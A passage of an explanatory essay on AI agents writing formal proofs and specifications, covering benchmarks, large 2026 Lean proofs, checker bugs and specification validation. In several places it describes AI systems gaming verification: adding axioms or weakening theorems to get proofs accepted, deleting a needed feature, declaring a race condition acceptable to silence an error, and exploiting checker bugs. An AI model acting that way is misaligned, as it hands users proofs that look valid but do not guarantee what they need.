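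3. By the end of 2030, will an AI system build verified software for at least 18 of 20 workplaces without help from a formal-methods specialist? The system learns the requirements from the staff and writes the specification, program and proof. After six months of use, a panel of staff and outside reviewers examines every complaint. A workplace counts as a failure if it has stopped using the software, if the program violates its specification, or if the specification omits or contradicts a need that the staff already had at the start. Needs that arose later do not count against the system.

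## Proving that a program meets its specification

Once people have settled on a specification, an agent can search for a proof without human judgement. It proposes a proof, runs the checker, and uses any error message to revise the proof, repeating this until the checker accepts it or the agent gives up. In 2026 AI companies ran this loop on a very large scale, mostly for mathematics but also for software.

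### How an agent finds a proof

Suppose that the clinic wants its program to report the longest wait on the list. An array `a` holds n waiting times, where n is at least 1:

```
m := a[0];  i := 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > m then m := a[i]
    i := i + 1
return m
```

One clause of the specification requires that no waiting time in the array exceeds m. Anyone who reads the loop can see that this holds, but when the agent runs Dafny's verifier, it reports that the clause might fail. The number of passes depends on n, so the verifier can't work through them one by one. Instead it relies on an invariant, here a condition that holds before the first pass and after every later one, and the agent has not written one yet. The agent therefore proposes:

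`for every k with 0 ≤ k < i, a[k] ≤ m`

Now the verifier reports a different error, because nothing rules out an i larger than n, and the condition would then refer to items that do not exist. The agent adds the invariant `1 ≤ i ≤ n`, and the verifier accepts the program. Before the first pass, i is 1 and m is a[0], so the condition holds. Each pass compares m with a[i] and keeps the larger, so the condition still holds after i increases by one. When the loop stops, i equals n and the condition covers the whole array.

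In a proof assistant, the error is often an unproved goal. With insertion sort, for example, the goal is to show that inserting an item into a sorted list keeps it sorted. The agent can state this goal as a lemma, use `sorry` in place of its proof, and check that the main proof now works. It then tries to prove the lemma, splitting it again if it is still too hard.

Splitting a proof also lets many agents share the work. In August 2026 Anthropic used Claude to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which rules out positive whole-number solutions to aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. According to Anthropic, the work was divided into "cards", each containing one theorem statement and, once the system had accepted it, a proof. A shared graph of the cards recorded which theorems depended on which. The finished proof used 29,511 theorems.

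### Training on the checker's verdict

Developers also use proof checkers to train models. Metz, writing in The New York Times, describes this as trial and error: through reinforcement learning, an AI system learns to write better Lean code. In a simple version, the model writes several proofs of one theorem. A program gives each proof a reward r, which is 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not, and then subtracts the average reward of the group:

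`A_i = r_i − average(r)`

If the checker accepts two of eight proofs, the average is 0.25. Each accepted proof gets a value of 0.75 and each rejected one −0.25. Training then changes the model's parameters in the direction

`Σ A_i ∇ log p(proof_i)`

where p(proof_i) is the probability that the model would write proof i, and ∇ log p points towards parameters that would make that proof more likely.

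If all eight proofs fail or all eight succeed, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the theorem. Developers therefore need theorems that the model can prove only sometimes, which they can get by splitting hard theorems into lemmas. They also have to stop the model from changing the theorem or adding axioms, because training would otherwise reward those changes as it does legitimate proofs.

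Skills a model learns from mathematics can carry over to code. The French company Mistral trained its open model Leanstral 1.5 mainly for mathematics, partly by reinforcement learning. Mistral says the model solves 587 of the 672 university competition problems in the benchmark PutnamBench, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs*. The model also found five previously unknown bugs in 57 open-source code repositories. This is evidence of some transfer, but finding a bug is easier than proving that a program has none, and nobody knows how many bugs the model missed.

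### What the benchmarks ask

Three benchmarks give an idea of how quickly models have improved at proofs about programs:

| Benchmark | What people supply | What the AI adds | Size | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench (2024) | A Dafny program and its conditions, with the hints removed | Invariants and other hints | More than 750 programs | 68%, at publication | 96%, in 2025 |
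| Verina (2025), proof task | A Lean program and its specification | The proof | 189 programs | 3.6%, at publication | 100%, company claim |
| VeriSoftBench (2026) | A theorem from a real Lean project, with the project's definitions and lemmas | The proof | 500 theorems | 65% for Gemini 3 Pro and 69% for Aristotle | 94%, company claim |

OpenAI's o4-mini got the early score on Verina, with one attempt at each proof. Verina also has tasks in which models write the program or the specification. The VeriSoftBench scores and the later Verina score come from a press release by Logical Intelligence (2026), which makes the proving agent Aleph. The company says Verina's creators independently confirmed the 100%. It doesn't mention a similar check of the 94%, or say how many attempts Aleph made and what they cost.

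Even if both figures are right, they measure only part of the work of verifying a program. A score of 94% leaves about one theorem in 17 without a proof, and a project usually needs all of its theorems. The developers of the VeriSoftBench projects had also done much of the expert's work by choosing the definitions, dividing the main results into lemmas and establishing that the theorems were provable. An agent that starts with only a program and its specification has to do all this itself. And because the projects are public, some of the proofs may have been in a model's training data.

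In Vericoding, a larger benchmark from 2025, the AI is given a specification and has to write both the program and the proof. Standard models of the time succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Those models are now old, but the gaps between the languages show why a single percentage for "verified programming" would mean little. Dafny's solver fills in many steps that a Lean user has to write out, and the tasks also differed between languages.

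### Verified software built by agents

In February 2026 a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library in C, as a Lean program called lean-zip. It passed the library's test suite and then proved the new program correct, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a set of slides by Lean's creator that calls the result unexpected. De Moura's slides from May show the main theorem. For every input smaller than 1 GiB and every compression level,

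`decompress(compress(data, level)) = data`

This equation would also be true of two programs that copied the data without compressing it, so the tests still matter. They can show that lean-zip makes files smaller and reads files that other programs have compressed.

A more demanding example is con-leche, a proof checker for Lean written in Lean. Claude wrote it and proved it consistent, and Lean's developers began to ship it in October 2026. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they have a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation in which all the theorems are true. No interpretation makes a contradiction true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one.

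The program is also fast enough for daily use. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than Lean's official kernel. Experts in formal methods have often had to give up speed to make a program easier to verify, so the proof and the speed together are a better sign than the proof alone.

But Claude worked "under heavy supervision" by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, so con-leche is guided work by the grades set out above. De Moura's announcement doesn't give the size of the program, its cost or the hours Breitner spent on it, so nobody can compare the effort with the 20 person-years of seL4. Breitner then used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm.

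Agents can also repair old proofs. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes one case. Ochem is chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proof. Seven years earlier, he had proved that some routines for copying memory were correct. The code had not changed, but the current prover used different rules of thumb to search for proofs and could no longer complete this one. Ochem estimated the repair would take him several days. He gave an agent the code, the tools and his old blog post about the proof, briefly discussed the strategy with it and added a few high-level hints. The agent finished in about an hour.

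He then asked the agent to make the proof easier for the prover, and the agent cut the time limit for each check from 600 seconds to 120. Most of the running time went to the prover rather than the AI.

The task suited an agent unusually well. Ochem knew that the code was correct, so the agent could not waste time trying to prove a false theorem. The old assertions in the code recorded much of why it was correct, and the prover identified each check that failed. Ochem has a commercial interest in the result, but AdaCore has published the changes and anyone with the tools can rerun them. The case is good evidence that agents can do routine proof maintenance when the author is there to advise, but we can learn little from one successful repair about how often they fail.

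### The large Lean proofs of 2026

The strongest evidence of what agents can do with a fixed theorem comes from mathematics. Three projects from the second half of 2026 are each far longer than any proof about software mentioned so far:

| Project | Lines of Lean | Time and people |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic | 13 million | Dozens of agents, 11 days |
| Stacks Project, Axiom Math | About 16 million | A fleet of agents, with an in-house Lean expert at first |
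| Riemann Hypothesis, Alpöge | 17 million | One mathematician and Claude, about six weeks |

The seL4 proof has 200,000 lines of Isabelle, so the shortest of these proofs is 65 times as long. But length is a poor measure of difficulty. Anthropic counts about 2.5 million lines of the Fermat proof as generated boilerplate, and the argument followed mathematics that people had published decades earlier.

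Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem. He compiled Anthropic's code himself, but he said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. This matters less for software, because a company that wants to know whether its program is correct rarely needs a new idea from the proof. In the Xena Project blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard recounts that his own machine ran out of memory and that Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He warns readers not to believe claims that a proof has been checked in Lean until someone has compiled the code.

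The Stacks Project is an online reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Axiom Math, a start-up, announced in November that its agents had translated all 7,654 pages into Lean, at about 2,100 lines per page. The hard part was keeping thousands of definitions consistent with one another, which is also a problem in large software projects. According to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Axiom's team gave the agents only a loose hierarchy and let them find their own tasks. A Lean expert initially taught the agents what good definitions look like, and the company's chief executive, Carina Hong, says they later learned this on their own, though this is the company's account of its own product.

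A month before, in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven mathematicians who work on Lean had warned against this kind of haste. They accept that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but expect a badly managed rush to formalise everything to do lasting damage to the quality of the library. If later proofs build on an awkward or wrong definition, each addition makes that definition harder to correct.

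No complete argument for the Riemann Hypothesis existed before. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a four-page statement and the Lean code, but no human-readable proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting and replaced the one technique that did not carry over. Claude worked out how to complete the argument and, he wrote, "far outpaced me" near the end. He warned that his own summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

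Outsiders have checked the proof thoroughly. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file of raw proof steps. They ran the checkers on this file alone, so no malicious code in the original could interfere. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks, which *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) summarises. All 175,187 modules had compiled. A few repeat checks were still running on 22 November, but none of the finished ones had found an error. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and also found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

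The remaining doubts are about understanding and credit. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize, and that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof. If a machine can prove something that the person using it cannot follow, long and difficult proofs may not require experts for much longer. However, Alpöge, a specialist in the field, still chose the problem and the approach.

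### Why software is harder to pin down

Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of the verification start-up &Truth, told Metz that the methods behind these mathematical results can be applied to software in the same way. His company hopes to verify in hours or days what takes experts years. This is plausible for finding the proof, since a Lean proof about a program consists of the same kinds of steps as one about prime numbers. Metz adds that training AI to verify code is significantly harder, that software is messier than mathematics, and that somebody has to write the specification first.

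Part of the difficulty is that programs come with their own definitions. The Riemann Hypothesis takes only a few lines to state because experts had already added the zeta function to Mathlib and checked it. When the library lacks the necessary concepts, mathematicians have the same problem as programmers. For example, Axiom's agents have proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the groups from which all finite groups are built. According to the Xena Project post, a reader would have to check around 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions to be sure that the theorem is the right one. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. He considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right, since a garbled version of a deep theorem would probably be false and therefore have no proof.

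That reassurance is rarely available for software. The clinic's specification is just as provable without the clause about ties as with it. A hospital's booking system may also need hundreds of definitions that no other program uses and that no community of experts has spent years vetting.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that much depends on having the right statement of what the code should do. Its researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of older versions of four open-source projects, which contained 21 known bugs where the code broke a rule it was supposed to follow. In one method, the model wrote informal correctness proofs, which no proof checker verified. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that this method found all 21 bugs when the researchers supplied the rule, but only eight when the model had to infer it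 from the code. The model may have remembered some of the older bugs from its training, which could have raised both results but would not explain the large difference between them.

VeriSoftBench found that systems tuned to the style of Mathlib, a library of formalized mathematics, transferred poorly to software projects, where a proof may depend on a long chain of definitions and lemmas from other files. Aleph's later score suggests that this gap can close. But a software project, unlike a mathematical conjecture, also keeps changing while the agent works on it.

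### How machine-made proofs fail

The easiest failures to detect are steps that the agent never proved. In Lean, a theorem that relies on `sorry` compiles with a warning, and `sorry` also appears in the theorem's list of axioms. An agent may instead assume the difficult step as a new axiom, which produces no warning but still appears in the list. A user can compare the list with Lean's three standard axioms without understanding the proof.

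It is safer to compare a theorem's axioms with Lean's three standard ones than with an earlier printout. *The Footprint Moved*, from the small website Artificial Wasteland, reports that when the site's makers rechecked 26 Lean files behind their pages, eight theorems listed an extra axiom, which was one of the standard three. A new release of Lean had started deriving a basic fact differently, but the theorems meant the same as before.

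A weakened theorem is harder to notice, because the proof is complete and uses only acceptable axioms. At the clinic, an agent that could not find the invariant for the longest wait might add a precondition that the list contains exactly one patient. The loop would then never run, and the verifier would accept the routine with only the trivial invariants `1 ≤ i ≤ n` and `m = a[0]`. If another verified routine calls it with a longer list, the verifier reports an error at that call. If an ordinary web page does so, no error is reported, and the clinic wrongly believes that the result is guaranteed.

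When people have approved a formal statement in advance, as the Lean community did for the Riemann Hypothesis, a tool can compare it with what the agent proved. When the original statement exists only in prose, an expert has to compare it with the formal one. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. The Xena Project post estimates that for around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI claimed only that the code went with the papers, but a reader could still wrongly take "checked in Lean" to mean that a whole paper had been checked. Artificial Wasteland found 13 statements on its own pages that claimed more than the files proved.

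Bugs in the checker are rarer and more serious, since every other safeguard depends on it. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a proof, made with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply a rule that halves an even number and replaces an odd number N with 3N + 1, you eventually reach 1. Nobody has found an exception. Lean's kernel and a recent version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, both accepted the proof, which contained no `sorry`.

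The proof was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions, so a proof could hide a meaningless expression there. Nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated bug elsewhere. The proof exploited both bugs by using an expression that Lean's kernel didn't check and nanoda wrongly accepted. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of his report. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so nanoda's current version would have rejected the proof.

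The usual argument for running several checkers is that a bug in one version is "unlikely to be present in another" (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). The false Collatz proof got past two checkers that did not share a bug. Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, took this as support for his long-standing doubts. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the method still works, since the false proof needed two separate bugs and an outdated copy of nanoda.

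Both are right about the case, but the risk depends on who writes the proof. A person who makes an honest mistake is very unlikely to hit bugs in two checkers at once, but an agent that makes thousands of attempts and stops only when the checkers accept one may well find such a combination if it exists. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Verified checkers such as con-leche are a better defence because they remove a whole class of mistakes. But the official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, so users still rely on a program that nobody has verified.

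Most software also depends on things outside the proof, such as hardware, compilers and libraries. Trail of Bits exploited a bug of this kind for its bogus proof. One of Lean's functions for cutting up strings is logically defined to return nothing when the requested piece is at an astronomically large position, but the compiled version returned the entire string. Trail of Bits turned this disagreement into a contradiction, but someone could also have written an ordinary program with that function and proved it correct from the logical definition. The proof would have been valid, with nothing suspicious among its axioms, but the running program could still have returned the wrong string, and only a test or an accident would have revealed the error.

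De Moura acknowledges this limit for con-leche, whose proof does not cover the compiler or the runtime (the supporting code that every Lean program needs). The Rust version reduces the risk, because the same bug is unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers, but few companies will build every program twice.

Finally, a proof can stop working after a change to the program, the library or the prover. The failure is easy to see because the checker rejects the proof, but the error doesn't show whether the program is now wrong. Ochem's code was still correct when its proof failed. At Artificial Wasteland, two of the 26 files no longer compiled under the latest Lean. If agents can repair most broken proofs in an hour, frequent changes become practical, which would remove one of the main burdens of verifying ordinary software.

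Con-leche will test this. Arthur Adjedj is renovating Lean's official kernel, and each change has to be made in con-leche too. In October Breitner was still reviewing the changes and patching the proof.

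## Writing a specification that says what was meant

Suppose two clinics send a proof checker the same file, which contains a sorting routine, its specification and a proof that the routine meets it. The specification puts urgent patients first and keeps equally urgent ones in order of arrival. The first clinic wants this order. The second wants equally urgent patients seen from oldest to youngest, but nobody there told the programmer, so the specification is wrong for that clinic. Any checker, however powerful, must still give both clinics the same answer, because it receives the same file from each.

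Tools can catch some bad specifications from the text alone. A solver can often find that two clauses contradict each other, so no program could meet both, or that a clause is true whatever the program does, like the import rule that Hillel Wayne found in an AI-written specification. Most wrong specifications have neither fault. Some programs meet them and others don't, and logic alone can't show which such specification is the one that was meant. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), who developed the IronSpec framework for testing specifications, write that specifications by nature "cannot be proven correct". Length adds to the difficulty, because long formal texts have bugs much as long programs do. Diminished Capacity's *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* gives the example of the formal description of the C language that a verified compiler needs, which can be very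 long.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that because people's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, getting from one to the other must involve an informal step. They also argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing its proof and using the result, and that nobody would do this for the long, dull proof of a program. Proof checkers have largely answered the second argument, because nobody has to read a proof that a machine has checked, but they don't remove the informal step.

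### A rule that forbids password resets

The rule that marcosdumay proposed for web applications, that an anonymous user must never edit any data except through the create-account form, sounds both sensible and complete. To formalise it, let r be any request that the program handles. Write user(r) for the account that is logged in, or "anonymous" if there is none, form(r) for the form that sent the request, and changes(r) for the set of stored items that the request alters. The rule becomes:

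```
for every request r:
    if user(r) = anonymous and changes(r) is not empty
    then form(r) = create-account
```

Now a patient forgets her password. October CMS's *Password Reset*, a page of instructions for building websites, describes the usual procedure. On the login page, the user asks for an e-mail with a link containing a code, called a token, that identifies her reset request. The link opens a page where she can choose a new password. She can't log in, so user(r) is anonymous when she submits it. This request changes a stored password and comes from the reset form, so the rule forbids it.

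If the program stores the token when she asks for the e-mail, a strict reading of the rule forbids that request too. It also forbids an ordinary login on any site that records login times, because the person who submits the login form is anonymous until the login succeeds.

The rule is still consistent, since a program without password resets or login records can satisfy it. An agent trying to prove that an existing website follows the rule would fail because of the password reset page. Ideally it would report the conflict, but it could also delete the page and complete the proof. The clinic would then only find out when a patient needed to reset a password.

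A careless repair is worse. If the agent adds "or form(r) = reset-password" to the last line, the reset page works again and the proof succeeds, but the rule now lets that page change anything, including a stranger's password. A safer version limits what the page may do:

```
    then form(r) = create-account
      or ( form(r) = reset-password
           and r carries a valid token for some account x
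           and r changes only x's password and the token )
```

The step that sends the e-mail needs a similar exception. The original exception is also too broad, because it names the create-account form without limiting what the form may change. A program could obey the rule and still let a newcomer overwrite somebody else's account by registering with that person's e-mail address.

People usually notice when a rule is too strict, because something they need stops working, but a rule that is too loose makes the proof easier and gives nobody a reason to complain until someone abuses it.

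Anyone who has forgotten a password could have noticed the first fault, as could the receptionist who takes calls from locked-out patients. They don't need to read the formula, but somebody has to ask them whether a person who isn't logged in should ever be able to change anything else. The holes are harder to spot, and finding them takes someone who thinks like an attacker, such as a security engineer. Training in formal logic doesn't help find the fault or the holes, except that anyone writing a formula has to decide what "data" and "anonymous" mean. A language model would probably mention password resets if someone asked it for exceptions to the rule, because they are common on websites and documentation like October CMS's is public.

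### Writing TLA+ from a description

In a study presented in July 2026, Bisharat and colleagues at Loyola University Chicago tested how well 30 language models write TLA+ specifications from descriptions in ordinary language. At most 26.6% of the outputs were syntactically correct, meaning the parser accepted them, and only 8.6% were "semantically correct", meaning they passed the model checker TLC.

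The group collected 205 specifications from the TLA+ Foundation's public examples but reserved most of them for worked examples and tuning. They tested the models on 26, which covered distributed protocols, concurrency problems and puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi. The descriptions were comments taken from the original files, and some files had far more comments than others.

Twenty-five of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. They ranged from a Llama model with one billion parameters to a Qwen model with 235 billion, and included models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Google. The group prompted each of these models in four ways. With few-shot prompting, the model saw three worked examples. Progressive prompting added instructions for each part of the specification. In the other two, the model had to fill in the missing middle or second half of a specification. The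 five commercial models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, received only few-shot prompts.

| Model | Prompting | Accepted by the parser | Passed TLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 open-weight models, average | Few-shot | 26.6% | 0% |
| 25 open-weight models, average | Progressive | 24.9% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek r1, 8 billion parameters | Progressive | 15 of 26 | 14 of 26 |
| GPT-5 | Few-shot | 26 of 26 | 7 of 26 |
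| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Few-shot | 24 of 26 | 3 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Few-shot | 23 of 26 | 1 of 26 |

The two main figures are thus averages over the open-weight models, many of which are small, and the best models did much better. The web page for the study by Bisharat and colleagues states that only progressive prompting led to TLC passes, but all five commercial models had at least one pass with few-shot prompts. The zeros for the open-weight models are also weak evidence of what those models can do. By the group's own count, faults in the test environment, such as TLC failing to find a file, caused at least 97% of the TLC failures in the three set-ups where no open-weight model passed.

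The models had no tools, got one attempt per specification under each kind of prompt, and never saw an error message. A parser would have caught many of their mistakes immediately. More than 243 outputs lacked the row of four equals signs that ends every TLA+ file, and others contained semicolons, which many programming languages use but TLA+ doesn't. Wayne had already let Claude 3.7 run the parser and correct its own work, and it fixed many errors in a large specification that way (Computer Things, *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users*, 2025). The 26.6% therefore measures how well mostly small models write an uncommon language on the first attempt, without the parser that an engineer would normally let them run.

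A pass in TLC is weaker evidence than the phrase "semantically correct" suggests. Take this specification of the clinic's waiting list:

```
Init:  the list is empty
Next:  the list stays as it is
```

The property to check is that no routine patient is ahead of an urgent one. TLC visits the only reachable state, finds no violation and reports success, although the specification describes a clinic without patients. TLC doesn't take the ordinary-language description as input, so it can't detect that the patients are missing. It checks only the listed properties, and only for systems of limited size. A reasonable specification can also fail, for example because of an error in the separate configuration file that sets what TLC checks.

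### Modelling systems that already exist

*SysMoBench* (Cheng et al., 2026) gets around part of this problem by comparing specifications with running code. It gives models the code of eleven real systems, including the database etcd, leader election in the coordination service ZooKeeper, and several operating system locks. The model must write a TLA+ specification of what the code does, and the specification must compile and run in TLC. The team also records the real system at work and cuts the recording into steps, each with a state, an action and the state that followed. TLC then checks whether the specification allows that action to lead from the first state to the second. Finally, TLC checks whether the specification satisfies properties the team supplied.

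The Specula team reported in its SIGOPS article that by May 2026 most leading models scored close to 100% on syntax. The same models averaged about 46% on conformance to the recorded behaviour and 41% on the supplied properties, though Gemini 3.1 reached 81% on the properties. The models had little trouble with simple locks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 25% overall on two of the distributed systems.

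One of the errors shows how a wrong specification can look right to a reader. When ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, each keeps only the latest vote from every other server, so a new vote replaces the old one. Claude Sonnet wrote a rule that adds the new vote to a set and keeps the old one, which is how many textbooks describe voting. The specification could therefore count two votes from the same server. Sonnet also made servers reject messages with a higher round number than their own. When real servers receive such a message, which happens in every election, they raise their own number and then process it.

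The models got these results with a lot of help. The expert-written prompt for etcd lists the message types and the four states a server can be in, explains the voting rules and names the features to leave out. Choosing these details is much of the work of specifying a system, and someone who could write that prompt could nearly write the specification. The models also didn't have to think of any properties, because the team wrote property templates and a separate model adapted them to each specification.

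The Specula team found that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can read a code repository and decide on their own what to model. The team's own agent, Specula, got full scores for conformance and properties on the current tasks. The team also develops the benchmark, so an outside test on unfamiliar systems would be more convincing. Still, Specula scored far higher than models without tools, which is good evidence that the low figures in both studies reflect models working without feedback and shouldn't be taken as a limit on AI. The newest detailed results are from May 2026, and nobody seems to have published comparable ones for that autumn's models.

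Full conformance covers only what the recordings contain. In one run, the recording did not include one of a lock's actions, so the test could not check that part of the specification. Adding a new system to the benchmark still requires manual work.

More importantly, Specula can compare its specification with what etcd's code does, whereas a clinic that wants a new program has no code to compare with. If the code is wrong, a specification that matches it exactly contains the same mistake. The supplied properties might reveal the mistake, but that check depends on people having written them.

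### Ways to find a wrong specification

People can test a specification before there is any program to verify, starting with examples. Suppose that Ana (urgent) arrives at 9:00, Ben (routine) at 9:05 and Cem (urgent) at 9:10. The staff look at some possible waiting lists and mark each as right or wrong. A tool then checks which lists the specification allows:

| List | Staff's judgement | Specification without the clause on ties | Specification with it |
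|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Cem, Ben | Right | Accepts | Accepts |
| Cem, Ana, Ben | Wrong | Accepts | Rejects |
| Ben, Ana, Cem | Wrong | Rejects | Rejects |

The second row reveals the missing clause. If a specification rejects a list that the staff consider right, it is too strict. IronSpec includes a version of this method in which developers prove that the specification handles particular examples as they intended. The staff need no training for their part, but the method can only find faults that affect at least one of the examples. If no example includes two patients of equal urgency, the examples will not show that the clause on ties is missing.

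Random testing helps with this. In property-based testing, a programmer states a property and a tool tries it on thousands of generated inputs. The tool can test a specification by looking for inputs on which it accepts an output it should reject. In May 2026 the computer scientist Ilya Sergey reported in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* that this approach flagged as too weak around 10% of the human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks for verified programming. He also reported that, for specifications written by language models, such tests were surprisingly better at finding faults than symbolic methods, which try to prove or refute statements about the specification.

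So experts leave clauses out too, even in specifications that other researchers use to grade AI. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on this problem, illustrates property-based testing with a sorting routine. Its sample property requires only that the result be in order, so the routine that returns an empty list would also pass.

Another method makes small changes to a trusted program. In the insertion sort described earlier, a tool might change the test that decides where a new item goes from a ≤ h to a < h. The altered routine still returns a sorted list with the same items, but it reverses the order of equal ones. If it passes when the tool tests it against the specification without the clause on ties, that shows the specification doesn't fix the order of equal items. Someone then has to decide whether that order matters. It probably would to a clinic, but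 not to someone sorting plain numbers, because equal numbers look the same.

The result depends on the changes the tool tries. Some have no effect on the program's behaviour, so no specification should reject them. There are other changes the tool would never try. If children should go ahead of adults and neither the program nor the specification mentions age, no small change to the program is likely to reveal the omission. IronSpec also does the reverse, changing the specification and checking how the program compares. This and the framework's other methods led to the discovery of ten specification bugs in six verified systems.

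A third check is to have an AI translate the formal specification back into ordinary language without seeing the original request, and then have a person compare the two texts. This can reveal a swapped "for every" and "there is", provided the AI translates the formula literally and doesn't change it to what the author probably meant. It would not have helped with the access rule, because the problem was in the original sentence, and an accurate translation would read almost exactly like it. It would be better to ask the AI what follows from the rule, so that the list of consequences includes "a patient who has forgotten her password cannot choose a new one". There seems to be no published figure for how many faults people catch in this way.

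Finally, two authors can each write a specification independently from the same request. A tool then tries to prove that the two are equivalent. If it can't, it looks for an output that only one of them accepts. The staff only have to say whether that output is right, without reading either specification.

How much this helps depends on whether the authors make the same mistakes. Take a specification with 20 clauses, and suppose that each author gets 5% of clauses wrong. One author working alone has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake. If the two err independently, and the staff correctly resolve every difference, the chance that a mistake remains is at most

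`1 − (1 − 0.05²)^20 ≈ 5%`

But suppose that half of each author's errors come from a misreading that both share. They then agree on a wrong version of 2.5% of the clauses, and the chance of a remaining mistake is at least

`1 − (1 − 0.025)^20 ≈ 40%`

Two copies of the same language model may well share misreadings of this kind, as may two people who have never worked in a clinic.

Most published results for these methods are counts of the faults they found. These counts don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults the specifications still contain. Researchers could measure a rate by planting known errors in good specifications, but planted errors tend to be simple, and it is much harder to imitate the omission of a requirement that nobody has thought of.

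Miryung Kim (2026), in a keynote to programming-language researchers, called validation the new bottleneck and proposed both trying to prove each candidate property and testing it on a real system. A property that passes the tests but has no proof is a conjecture worth proving. If a proven property fails the tests, the proof probably assumed something false about the system.

### How much AI narrows the gap

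When Wayne tried Claude in 2025, it was good at the routine parts of TLA+. It explained error traces of more than 20 steps, rewrote a specification for one process to cover several, and turned precise descriptions of properties into correct formulas. It was poor at thinking of properties by itself. Computer Things also reports that when the model checker found a race condition (a fault that depends on which of two processes acts first), Claude often proposed declaring the race acceptable or assuming it never happens, which removes the error message without changing the system.

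Wayne's *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026) divides properties into obvious and subtle ones. An obvious property might fail because someone forgot to update a variable, while a subtle one fails because of concurrency or a cause several steps earlier. Wayne considers subtle properties the real reason to use formal methods, but he found that AI-written specifications mostly contained obvious ones. He found one specification with a complex property about stale data, but its author, Cheng Huang, was already an expert at writing specifications.

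A routine patient on the clinic's waiting list may never be seen if enough urgent patients arrive each day, because every morning's list puts urgent patients first, as the specification requires. Each day's list meets the specification, and the fault appears only over many days. To catch it, someone has to add the property that every patient is eventually seen. Wayne and his client could not get Claude to write this kind of property well. Once the model checker reports the failure, the staff still have to decide how long a routine patient may wait before moving up. Wayne wrote that his article might be "laughably obsolete by June", and newer agents may suggest such properties without prompting.

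Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Each gap between them is a substantial difficulty. Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a popular property-based testing tool that lets programmers test properties directly against the implementation. They don't have to write a full specification, but the tests cover only the inputs Hypothesis tries.

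The last gap remains even if the other levels agree. Suppose the clinic has repaired its access rule and proved that the website obeys it. A receptionist goes to lunch without logging out, and a visitor uses the computer to change a patient's record. In the formal model, user(r) is the receptionist, so the request is allowed. The proof is valid, but the model treats whoever is at the keyboard as the person who logged in.

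Hatfield-Dodds mostly criticises proposals to prove AI systems safe using a formal model of the world. He objects that this only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world well enough. For a machine that makes DNA, this would take knowledge of biology that nobody has. His objection has less force for a waiting list, whose setting people understand fairly well. He says he likes formal verification and broadly favours using AI to write verified software.

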